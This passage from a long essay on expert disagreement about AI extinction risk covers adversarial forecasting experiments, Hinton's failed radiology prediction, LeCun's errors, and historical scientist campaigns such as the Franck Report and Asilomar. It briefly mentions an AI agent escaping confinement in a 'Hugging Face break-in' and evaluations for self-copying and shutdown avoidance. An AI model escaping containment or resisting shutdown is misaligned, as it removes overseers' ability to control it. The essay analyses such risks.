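*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about guests on a popular podcast, offers an explanation that fits LeCun better. It traces the dispute over extinction to beliefs about whether people design the behaviour of complex systems or it emerges without a plan.

### An experiment in persuading each other

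In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spend eight weeks reading, talking and making forecasts (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. The two groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

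The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried experts lowered their estimates because governments had begun to pay attention to AI, not because a sceptic had persuaded them. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the failure to agree.

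The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events that would happen or not by 2030 and that ought to change somebody's mind. Arithmetic limits what a crux can do. If *C* is the event and *X* the catastrophe, a consistent forecaster's present estimate must satisfy

P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + P(not C) × P(X | not C).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks *C* has a 20% chance of happening. She would move to 3.4% if it happened and to 0.4% if it didn't. A worried participant who starts at 25% might have a crux that would move her to 6% or to 30%. These count as fairly informative cruxes, but the two people's estimates would still be far apart afterwards.

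One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, or a similar group would find an AI system with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory but said that real demonstrations would move them. The Hugging Face break-in partly tests that claim. It showed an agent escaping confinement, but not copying itself to avoid shutdown. LeCun's reaction shows that people can disagree about what the same event demonstrated.

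The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI doing severe damage to humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried experts gave 40%. But the median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried experts thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

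The project is not a substitute for a debate between Hinton and LeCun. Most of the sceptics were not AI researchers, and the worried experts were recruited through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Its most useful finding for a minister may be that people who give a low estimate of the risk are not necessarily indifferent to it. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

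### How the dispute looks to an audience

Both groups of forecasters expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. People who know less about a subject have even more reason to watch what experts think. In a 2015 experiment with 1,104 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, while their own beliefs and support for action rose by much less. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2014 that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy.

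If AI is similar, LeCun can weaken support for limits just by being visible, even if he doesn't win the argument. A debate in Toronto in June 2023 suggests how much an audience's view depends on who is speaking. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side beforehand, and a few per cent had moved away from it by the end.

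Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 without an opponent, though his interviewer raised objections. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none became more worried. The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most.

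The speaker co-wrote the study, which had no control group, and people who go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if people new to the subject mostly follow the expert they are listening to.

Journalists who want to be fair often quote one expert from each side. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler tested the effect of this with questions on which economists either largely agreed or were divided. Every participant saw how many experts took each view. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the two kinds of question apart than those who saw only the numbers.

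AI researchers have no near-unanimous view of the risks, but a story that contrasts Hinton with LeCun leaves out the many who expect AI to turn out well and still see a real chance of disaster. Another common framing, that LeCun is the only one of the three "godfathers" who isn't deeply worried, misleads by making him look isolated, when more than two in five of Field's respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

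Three laureates are too few to show what a field thinks. Even if they were a random sample of researchers, a split with exactly two of them sharing Hinton's worry would be almost equally likely whether half of all researchers shared it (37.5%) or four fifths did (38.4%).

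## Past predictions that failed

A minister deciding which scientists to believe might check how their earlier forecasts turned out, since counting laureates won't settle the question. Goldman thought track records could be a layperson's best evidence. Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, but ten years later American hospitals can't find enough of them.

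### Hinton and the radiologists

"People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton said at a conference in Toronto. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better", because it would get much more experience. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already. Bengio and Sutton were on stage with him, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody objected. The ten years ran out in November 2026, a date already given in the forum comment *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

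Gans separates Hinton's forecast that AI would learn to read medical images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was about machine learning, which Hinton knows as well as anyone, but whether the advice was good also depended on law, insurance, the demand for scans and what radiologists do all day. Gans thinks scientists too often use something they know to call for action they don't fully understand.

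The advice was badly wrong. Researchers at Yale counted 34,328 practising radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. That 12% rise was only slightly faster than population growth. The number of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, Imaging Technology News (2024) reported. The 26% growth that commentators often mention is a projection for 2055, from *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

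Radiologists' pay also rose. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives an average income of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, and Fortune later put the 2025 average at $571,000. Hospitals offered 1,449 training positions in 2025, up from 1,090 in 2010. If they had stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, there would have been more than 1,000 fewer new radiologists a year once the last trainees had qualified. Over ten years, that shortfall would have equaled more than a quarter of the 2022 workforce.

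His forecast about the technology was much more accurate. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 American regulators had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which radiologists working with AI found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

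Beating radiologists on one disease is much easier than replacing them, though. Many models look for a single condition in a single type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. General-purpose models handle more conditions and image types, but on a demanding diagnostic test in September 2025 the best one got about 30% right, compared with 83% for radiologists. On a new version of the test in 2026, the best model was almost as accurate as the radiologists but still more likely to be confidently wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Under a scoring system that penalizes misplaced confidence, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model 758. So Hinton was right within five years about some narrow tasks, and nearly right within ten about reading difficult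 scans in general.

Radiologists have adopted AI tools more slowly than engineers have built them. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of 215 breast specialists surveyed had started using cancer-detection software.

### Hinton's explanation

Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He gave a fuller explanation in June 2026 in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. One reason was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper. AI lets radiologists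 read scans faster, so hospitals do more scans.

A rough calculation shows how this can protect a job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, teaching, and talking to other doctors and patients. If AI did all the interpretation, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. If the other work grew in step with the number of scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once scans had risen by 56% (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). American imaging rose by 60% per insured patient between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals switched from film to digital images. But a reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the 36% figure understates how much time a typical radiologist spends on images. If the true share were 60%, scans would have to rise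 by 150% to keep all the radiologists employed.

Legal obstacles also matter, though Hinton didn't mention them in this part of the interview. Software that works without a doctor must meet a much higher regulatory standard than software that assists one. Malpractice insurers also often refuse to cover software that works alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

His other reason, he admitted, was that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found work that consisted entirely of reading scans. This is the mistake Ballantyne warns trespassers about, and Hinton may still be prone to it, since he again reasons from one example, a mother and her baby, when he describes how people might live safely with superintelligent machines.

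Hinton now says he was "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He may well be right, but this forecast has no date, so it can't fail and earns him little credit yet. His memory of the original remark is also unreliable. He recalled it as a hospital lecture, not a public statement, although cameras filmed him saying it on the conference stage. He was also too hard on himself, because he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within five years, when in 2016 he had said only that AI would do it better.

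### How critics use the case

Others have exaggerated the prediction much more. Bolt (2026) wrote in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton had expected the profession to disappear within five years. The column appeared on Townhall, a conservative news site, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Bolt asks what Hinton's mistake about a field close to his own implies about politicians and activists who want sweeping bans and know even less.

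Bolt is right that a confident expert can give harmful advice. But the same ignorance affects people who are confident that AI needs no new rules, and Bolt offers no separate evidence that they forecast better. Bolt also answers a warning about control by citing a mistaken prediction about jobs. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because regulators and insurers insisted that a human be responsible for each scan, so their example is poor support for an argument against regulation.

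Most people who cite radiology draw a narrower lesson about jobs. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that technology executives at Davos and a White House paper used radiology to reassure people about employment. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, thinks the example should make people humble about forecasting which jobs AI will eliminate. Gans goes further and compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. They seemed to be in more danger than almost anyone, so Gans argues that their survival should make us more confident about other workers.

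That argument has some force, but this job was unusually protected. Few others combine elastic demand, strict licensing and insurers who refuse to cover a machine. By contrast, machines already make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Still, the case is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adopt AI slowly.

### Simon, Minsky and GPT-2

Other Turing Award winners before Hinton also expected too much too soon. Herbert Simon, who shared the 1975 award for early work on AI and later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who had won the award the year before, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted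 him. The same article quoted him as warning that computers might take control permanently and, if we were lucky, keep us as pets.

LeCun has cited Minsky and Simon as members of earlier generations who believed that their newest method would soon match human intelligence, and he says people who expect this of language models are repeating the mistake. This history is a good reason to doubt anyone's predicted dates, especially when the forecaster helped invent the method. The same doubt applies to warnings about losing control of AI, which rest partly on expecting rapid progress. But Simon and Minsky were promising success for their own research programme, not warning against it. Such promises usually help a scientist raise money, so a warning that goes against the scientist's own interests can be much stronger evidence.

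In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version, warning that people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever were among the researchers who built it. LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

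Opponents of restrictions have cited GPT-2 as an example of a false alarm. The delay can't explain why so little went wrong, because little went wrong after the full release either. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage. But OpenAI was much less certain of the danger than the headlines about a model "too dangerous to release" suggested. It had described a possible danger and admitted that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. If it thought there was a 10% chance of serious misuse, it expected a good outcome and delayed the full release by nine months to find out.

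### LeCun and the limits of language models

LeCun has made confident mistakes in the opposite direction. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that an object lying on a table moves when you push the table, even if the model were as powerful as a "GPT-5000", because he thought no text explained this. Language models were getting his example right about a year later. This contradicted his prediction, though LeCun could say that the models had simply read discussions of his example, or that they still lack a robot's practical grasp of objects.

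He also had a mathematical argument, which he has presented in talks since 2023. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer with *n* pieces stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 pieces is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces almost never is. If the models behaved this way, long chains of reasoning would almost always fail.

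The algebra is correct, but the assumption that the model can't recover from a mistake was wrong. Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back. If they repaired 99% of their mistakes, the effective error rate would drop from 1% to 0.01%, and an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct about 90% of the time. Longer reasoning has made models much better at mathematics, where a single uncorrected mistake can ruin a proof. LeCun has since made an exception for mathematics and software when he describes what language models can't do.

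Hinton and Bengio also expected progress to be slower than it was. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer. His prediction about radiologists therefore doesn't show that he always expects too much from AI.

### A forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested predictions much more systematically than a collection of famous quotations can. From June to October 2022, before its project with sceptics and worried experts, it held a tournament with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. They forecast long-term risks and events within the next few years, so the institute could later check the short-term answers.

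In 2025 it found that both groups, superforecasters and specialists, had underestimated AI. Participants in the tournament had forecast when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest competition for school pupils. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had put the probability of it happening by then at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

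By late 2026 a gold medal in a school competition looks like a modest achievement. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. In November people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

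The institute checked whether the people who feared AI most were the better forecasters, and found no such pattern. Participants who had done well on the short-term questions held much the same range of views about extinction as those who had done badly. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. The superforecasters' larger errors about benchmarks don't show that their extinction estimate was wrong too.

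### Capability, adoption and danger

The table sorts the forecasts by whether they are about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or what harm it will cause.

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Capability | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Much too early |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | Capability | Average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | Much too early |
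| Hinton, 2016 | Capability | AI better than radiologists in 5 or perhaps 10 years | True for some tasks by 2017, nearly true for difficult scans in 2026 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Adoption | No need to train more radiologists | Wrong; the United States has a shortage |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Danger | People might misuse GPT-2 | Little sign of it |
| LeCun, 2022 | Capability | Text alone would never teach a model that objects move with a table | Wrong within about a year |
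| Tournament participants, 2022 | Capability | Olympiad gold in 2030 (specialists) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |

Since 2016, most errors in predicting AI capability have been underestimates, while Hinton overestimated how quickly hospitals would change. Warnings about loss of control depend heavily on capability and much less on adoption, so his radiology prediction is a poor guide to whether they are right. The table's only entry about danger is a precaution about a model far weaker than today's. Nobody has a long enough record of forecasting AI catastrophes for a minister to judge how good they are at it.

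### What one miss is worth

Some arithmetic can show how much the radiology mistake should cost Hinton. Suppose that good forecasters miss 30% of the time and poor ones 60%, and that the minister thinks he is equally likely to be either. After one miss, the probability that he is a good forecaster is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 33%.

A failed prediction should lower confidence in a forecaster, but one success would restore most of the loss. If good forecasters are right 70% of the time and poor ones 40%, a forecaster who starts with a 50% chance of being good falls to about 33% after a miss and returns to about 47% after a success. Hinton's early support for neural networks might count as at least a partial success.

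The minister mainly wants to know whether AI could escape human control, which she initially gives a 10% chance. Suppose a good forecaster would warn of this 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, while a poor one would warn 45% of the time either way. Hinton's warning should then raise her estimate to about 13.5% if she hasn't heard about his failed prediction about radiologists, and to about 12% if she has. The failed prediction reduces the warning's effect by roughly a third, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

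Even this assumes that predictions about radiology and loss of control test the same skill, which favors Hinton's critics. They also chose the radiology example because it was a striking failure. A fair test would use all of Hinton's dated forecasts, or a random sample of them, but the forum commenter knew of only this one. If one confident mistake is enough to dismiss Hinton's warnings, then LeCun's mistake about the table is also enough to dismiss his reassurances.

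### Quiet years

Another common reply to the warnings is that scientists have been predicting disaster since 2023 and it hasn't happened. How much this matters depends on what they predicted. Suppose a scientist says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years, spread evenly. That is half a percentage point a year, so even if she is right, there is a 98.5% chance that the first three years will pass without a catastrophe. Three such years should therefore lower a listener's confidence in her view only slightly, from 50% to 49.6% if he started out evenly divided between her view and the view that there is no risk.

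A bolder forecast loses more credibility when no catastrophe occurs. If a forecaster had given a 50% chance of catastrophe within five years, again spread evenly, the probability of three years without one would have been 70%. After three such years, the same listener should lower his confidence in that view from 50% to 41%. A forecaster who had said a catastrophe was certain within three years would be wrong.

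Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so every such forecast that anyone can check will have failed, however reasonable it was. This could become an excuse for never giving up a belief, so it is better to judge these forecasters on the smaller events they expect along the way. The break-in at Hugging Face counts slightly in favour of Russell, who had raised such a possibility in the Senate in 2023, but computer security specialists who don't expect a catastrophe could have foreseen it too.

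### Whether false alarms wear out an audience

Even if failed predictions are weak evidence about the danger, they may make people stop listening. In laboratory experiments described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told participants to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. A later warning frightened them less.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied a period when about three in four American tornado warnings were false alarms. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They may not have fully accounted for other differences between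 places, but the result is what one would expect if people had learned to ignore the warnings.

A false alarm doesn't always make people ignore the next warning. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996. An unnecessary evacuation order for the first hurricane had little influence on whether people left for the second. Many residents seem to have judged each storm separately, using what they could learn about its strength and path. Few people can judge the risks of AI this way, so they have to rely much more on whoever is giving the warning.

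How a scientist phrases a warning also affects how people respond to it. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, published in 2015, participants used overnight forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made them somewhat less likely to trust and follow the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions, and helped more than modestly reducing false alarms. Someone told there is a 30% chance of ice doesn't feel deceived when the road stays clear. Unlike the probabilities meteorologists calculate, though, Hinton's figures for AI are guesses.

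He can at least be careful with dates. If September 2027 passes uneventfully, his critics will be able to quote his remark that perhaps one year remained to set limits on AI, along with his earlier one about radiologists.

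## When governments act on scientists' warnings

Scientists can forecast accurately and still fail to change a government's decision. In June 1945, seven scientists at the University of Chicago predicted that dropping an atomic bomb on Japan without warning would set off an arms race, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. The United States still bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after they finished their report. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, though General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had expected it to need about twenty years.

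Later campaigns by scientists did better, partly because they had help from accidents, friendly officials and cheap substitutes that the Chicago scientists lacked.

### The atomic bomb

James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, led the Chicago group. In the Franck Report, he and his colleagues asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before deciding whether to use it in the war. But ten days earlier, a committee advising the secretary of war had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four physicists on the committee's scientific panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, then considered whether a demonstration could work. They replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.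 They gave this advice even though they also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

Leo Szilard, another of the Chicago seven, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. He and 69 other scientists signed it, but Groves held on to it, and Truman almost certainly didn't see it before Hiroshima. Opinion was divided even in Chicago. In a poll of 150 scientists there that July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan before full use, 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15% wanted whatever use was militarily most effective.

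Szilard had been much more successful in 1939, when he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He was then urging a president to keep up with a rival, whereas in the petition he urged one to hold back. Secrecy also prevented Franck and Szilard from appealing to the public, and officials who wanted to use the bomb could cite physicists at least as eminent as the two of them.

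### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

The government listened to Oppenheimer until he gave it unwelcome advice. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

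The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The charges covered his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the bomb, testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2 to 1 against him, and the commission upheld that decision 4 to 1 in June 1954. The majority said it relied on his associations and character, not his opinions. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

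Oppenheimer kept his reputation among physicists, but without access to secret documents he could no longer advise on weapons. The government had ended his influence without having to show that he was wrong about the hydrogen bomb.

Hinton and Bengio are much harder to silence in this way. Neither needs an American clearance to discuss AI, and both can speak to the public directly. Company leaders are more exposed because they need the government's goodwill. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about military uses of its models, not extinction, but another chief executive might still conclude that it is safer not to annoy the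 government.

### The test ban of 1963

The chemist Linus Pauling had better evidence for his campaign against nuclear tests than for his later, false claims about vitamin C. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the UN a petition from more than 9,000 scientists asking for an international agreement to stop the tests. It eventually had over 11,000 signatures. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests later that year, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

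Radioactive fallout gave Pauling an argument that Franck had lacked. In March 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific covered 23 Japanese fishermen in radioactive dust, and one of them died that September. Researchers could also measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Teller and others disputed how much harm the fallout did, but they could not deny its presence.

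The petition added to public pressure, but it was only one of several causes. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, supported a ban from inside the White House. The negotiators could not agree on inspections to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty reduced the fallout that worried parents, but the arms race that Pauling wanted to end continued. The weapons laboratories could go on testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

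The State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport in 1952 because of his politics. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures for his petition against nuclear testing, and he refused to give them.

### Missile defence

The scientists who wanted limits on missile defence had a less intuitive case, because they had to persuade governments not to protect their own cities. They argued that if one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence, and both would spend heavily without becoming safer. In a crisis, a country with a defence might also be tempted to strike first, hoping to shoot down any missiles the other side had left.

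American and Soviet scientists discussed the case against missile defences at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Soviet leaders at first thought the argument absurd, and in 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when President Johnson and his defence secretary put it to him. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

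Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control to an epistemic community of American physicists, economists and strategists, who developed it in the United States before it spread to Moscow. They had no nuclear war to study, so they had to persuade people with theory, as those who warn of superintelligence do. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives more credit to meetings between Soviet and American scientists. He argues that the structure of each state determined what these contacts could achieve. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but once they had persuaded it, hardly anyone could block the policy. American scientists could easily reach officials and senators, but their opponents could too.

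Soviet leaders also had a material reason to change their minds, because their defences around Moscow worked poorly and American technology was ahead. The scientists probably explained why a treaty would help both sides, and the military balance made Soviet leaders more willing to listen. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had the most direct success, mainly because they were asking for limits on themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about dangers such as a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, which might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, the pause held. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in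 February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. These precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. Congress considered legislation but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against it. The research had caused no accidents or injuries, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines when experience suggested that the risk was small.

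Berg's group could start a pause by stopping its own work, but Hinton and Bengio do not run the laboratories they want to restrain. Nor does any agency fund frontier AI as the NIH funded molecular biology. The nearest equivalent would be an agreement among the heads of the leading companies, which is roughly what Amodei proposes, but those companies face pressure from investors and competitors.

### The ozone layer

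In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Rowland called for a ban on their use in sprays. Manufacturers disputed the science, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when cheap substitutes for that use already existed.

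In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic hole. The hole must have been on the delegates' minds, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that they deliberately left it out of their discussions.

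The scientists had allies in government and industry. The State Department and the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a strong treaty on CFCs, and they prevailed over an interior secretary who reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had accepted international limits in 1986 and was working on substitutes. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that didn't join, so those countries couldn't easily take over the business.

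Molina and Rowland had much more influence on policy than Pauling did, because without their chemistry nobody would have known that spray cans threatened the ozone layer. They owed little of that influence to scientific honours, since they did not win their Nobel Prize until 1995. Berg also won his after his warning, in 1980, whereas Franck already had one when officials ignored him.

### What the successes had in common

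The table compares the campaigns on six conditions that might explain why governments acted.

| Campaign | Measurable harm | Visible incident | Experts agreed | Allies in government | Cheap alternative | Rivals unlikely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and Szilard, 1945: failed | No | No | No | Few | Doubtful | No |
| Test ban, 1963: partly succeeded | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Underground tests | Yes, since distant instruments could detect violations |
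| Missile defence, 1972: succeeded for 30 years | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes, not building it | Yes, if both kept the treaty |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976: succeeded | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Containment | Mostly |
| Ozone, 1987: succeeded | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Substitutes | Yes, because of trade limits |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Some | Yes | No | Some | For testing, not for slowing down | No |

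Two of these campaigns succeeded without measurable harm or a visible incident. Every successful campaign had allies, a cheap alternative and protection against rivals, which were mostly absent in 1945. But five famous cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary, and the pattern looks neater than it was because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. The cases do count against the idea that governments act once enough eminent scientists agree. Officials could nearly always cite some scientists on the other side.

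### Bletchley and Paris

Scientists gave much the same warning at the first and third AI summits, held at Bletchley Park and in Paris, which makes the two useful to compare. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced institutes to test such models.

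Six days before the Bletchley summit opened, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. Few heads of government have cited scientists so openly to justify an AI policy. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed the statement, and had visited Sunak in Downing Street shortly before it was published. He may have been acting on their warning as much as on Hinton's.

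In 2023, nobody had measured any harm from loss of control of AI, and experts disagreed about the risk. But Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject and backed the Bletchley summit, and the declaration signed there required very little of governments. China signed it too, so no country feared losing ground to China by signing. That October, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors had called for licensing and for powers to halt development, but the governments did not adopt those proposals.

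The scientists had a stronger written case by the Paris summit of February 2025, because Bengio and 96 contributors had published the first full International AI Safety Report less than two weeks before. But the American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. France used the event to announce €109 billion of investment. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

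Governments did less at the second meeting, though the evidence was no weaker. By then the scientists had lost their allies in Washington. President Trump had taken office in January and cancelled his predecessor's order on AI oversight on his first day. That same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed nearly as good as the best American ones. This made the race with China look much closer, so slowing down looked more like handing a lead to a rival.

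### The White House after the break-in

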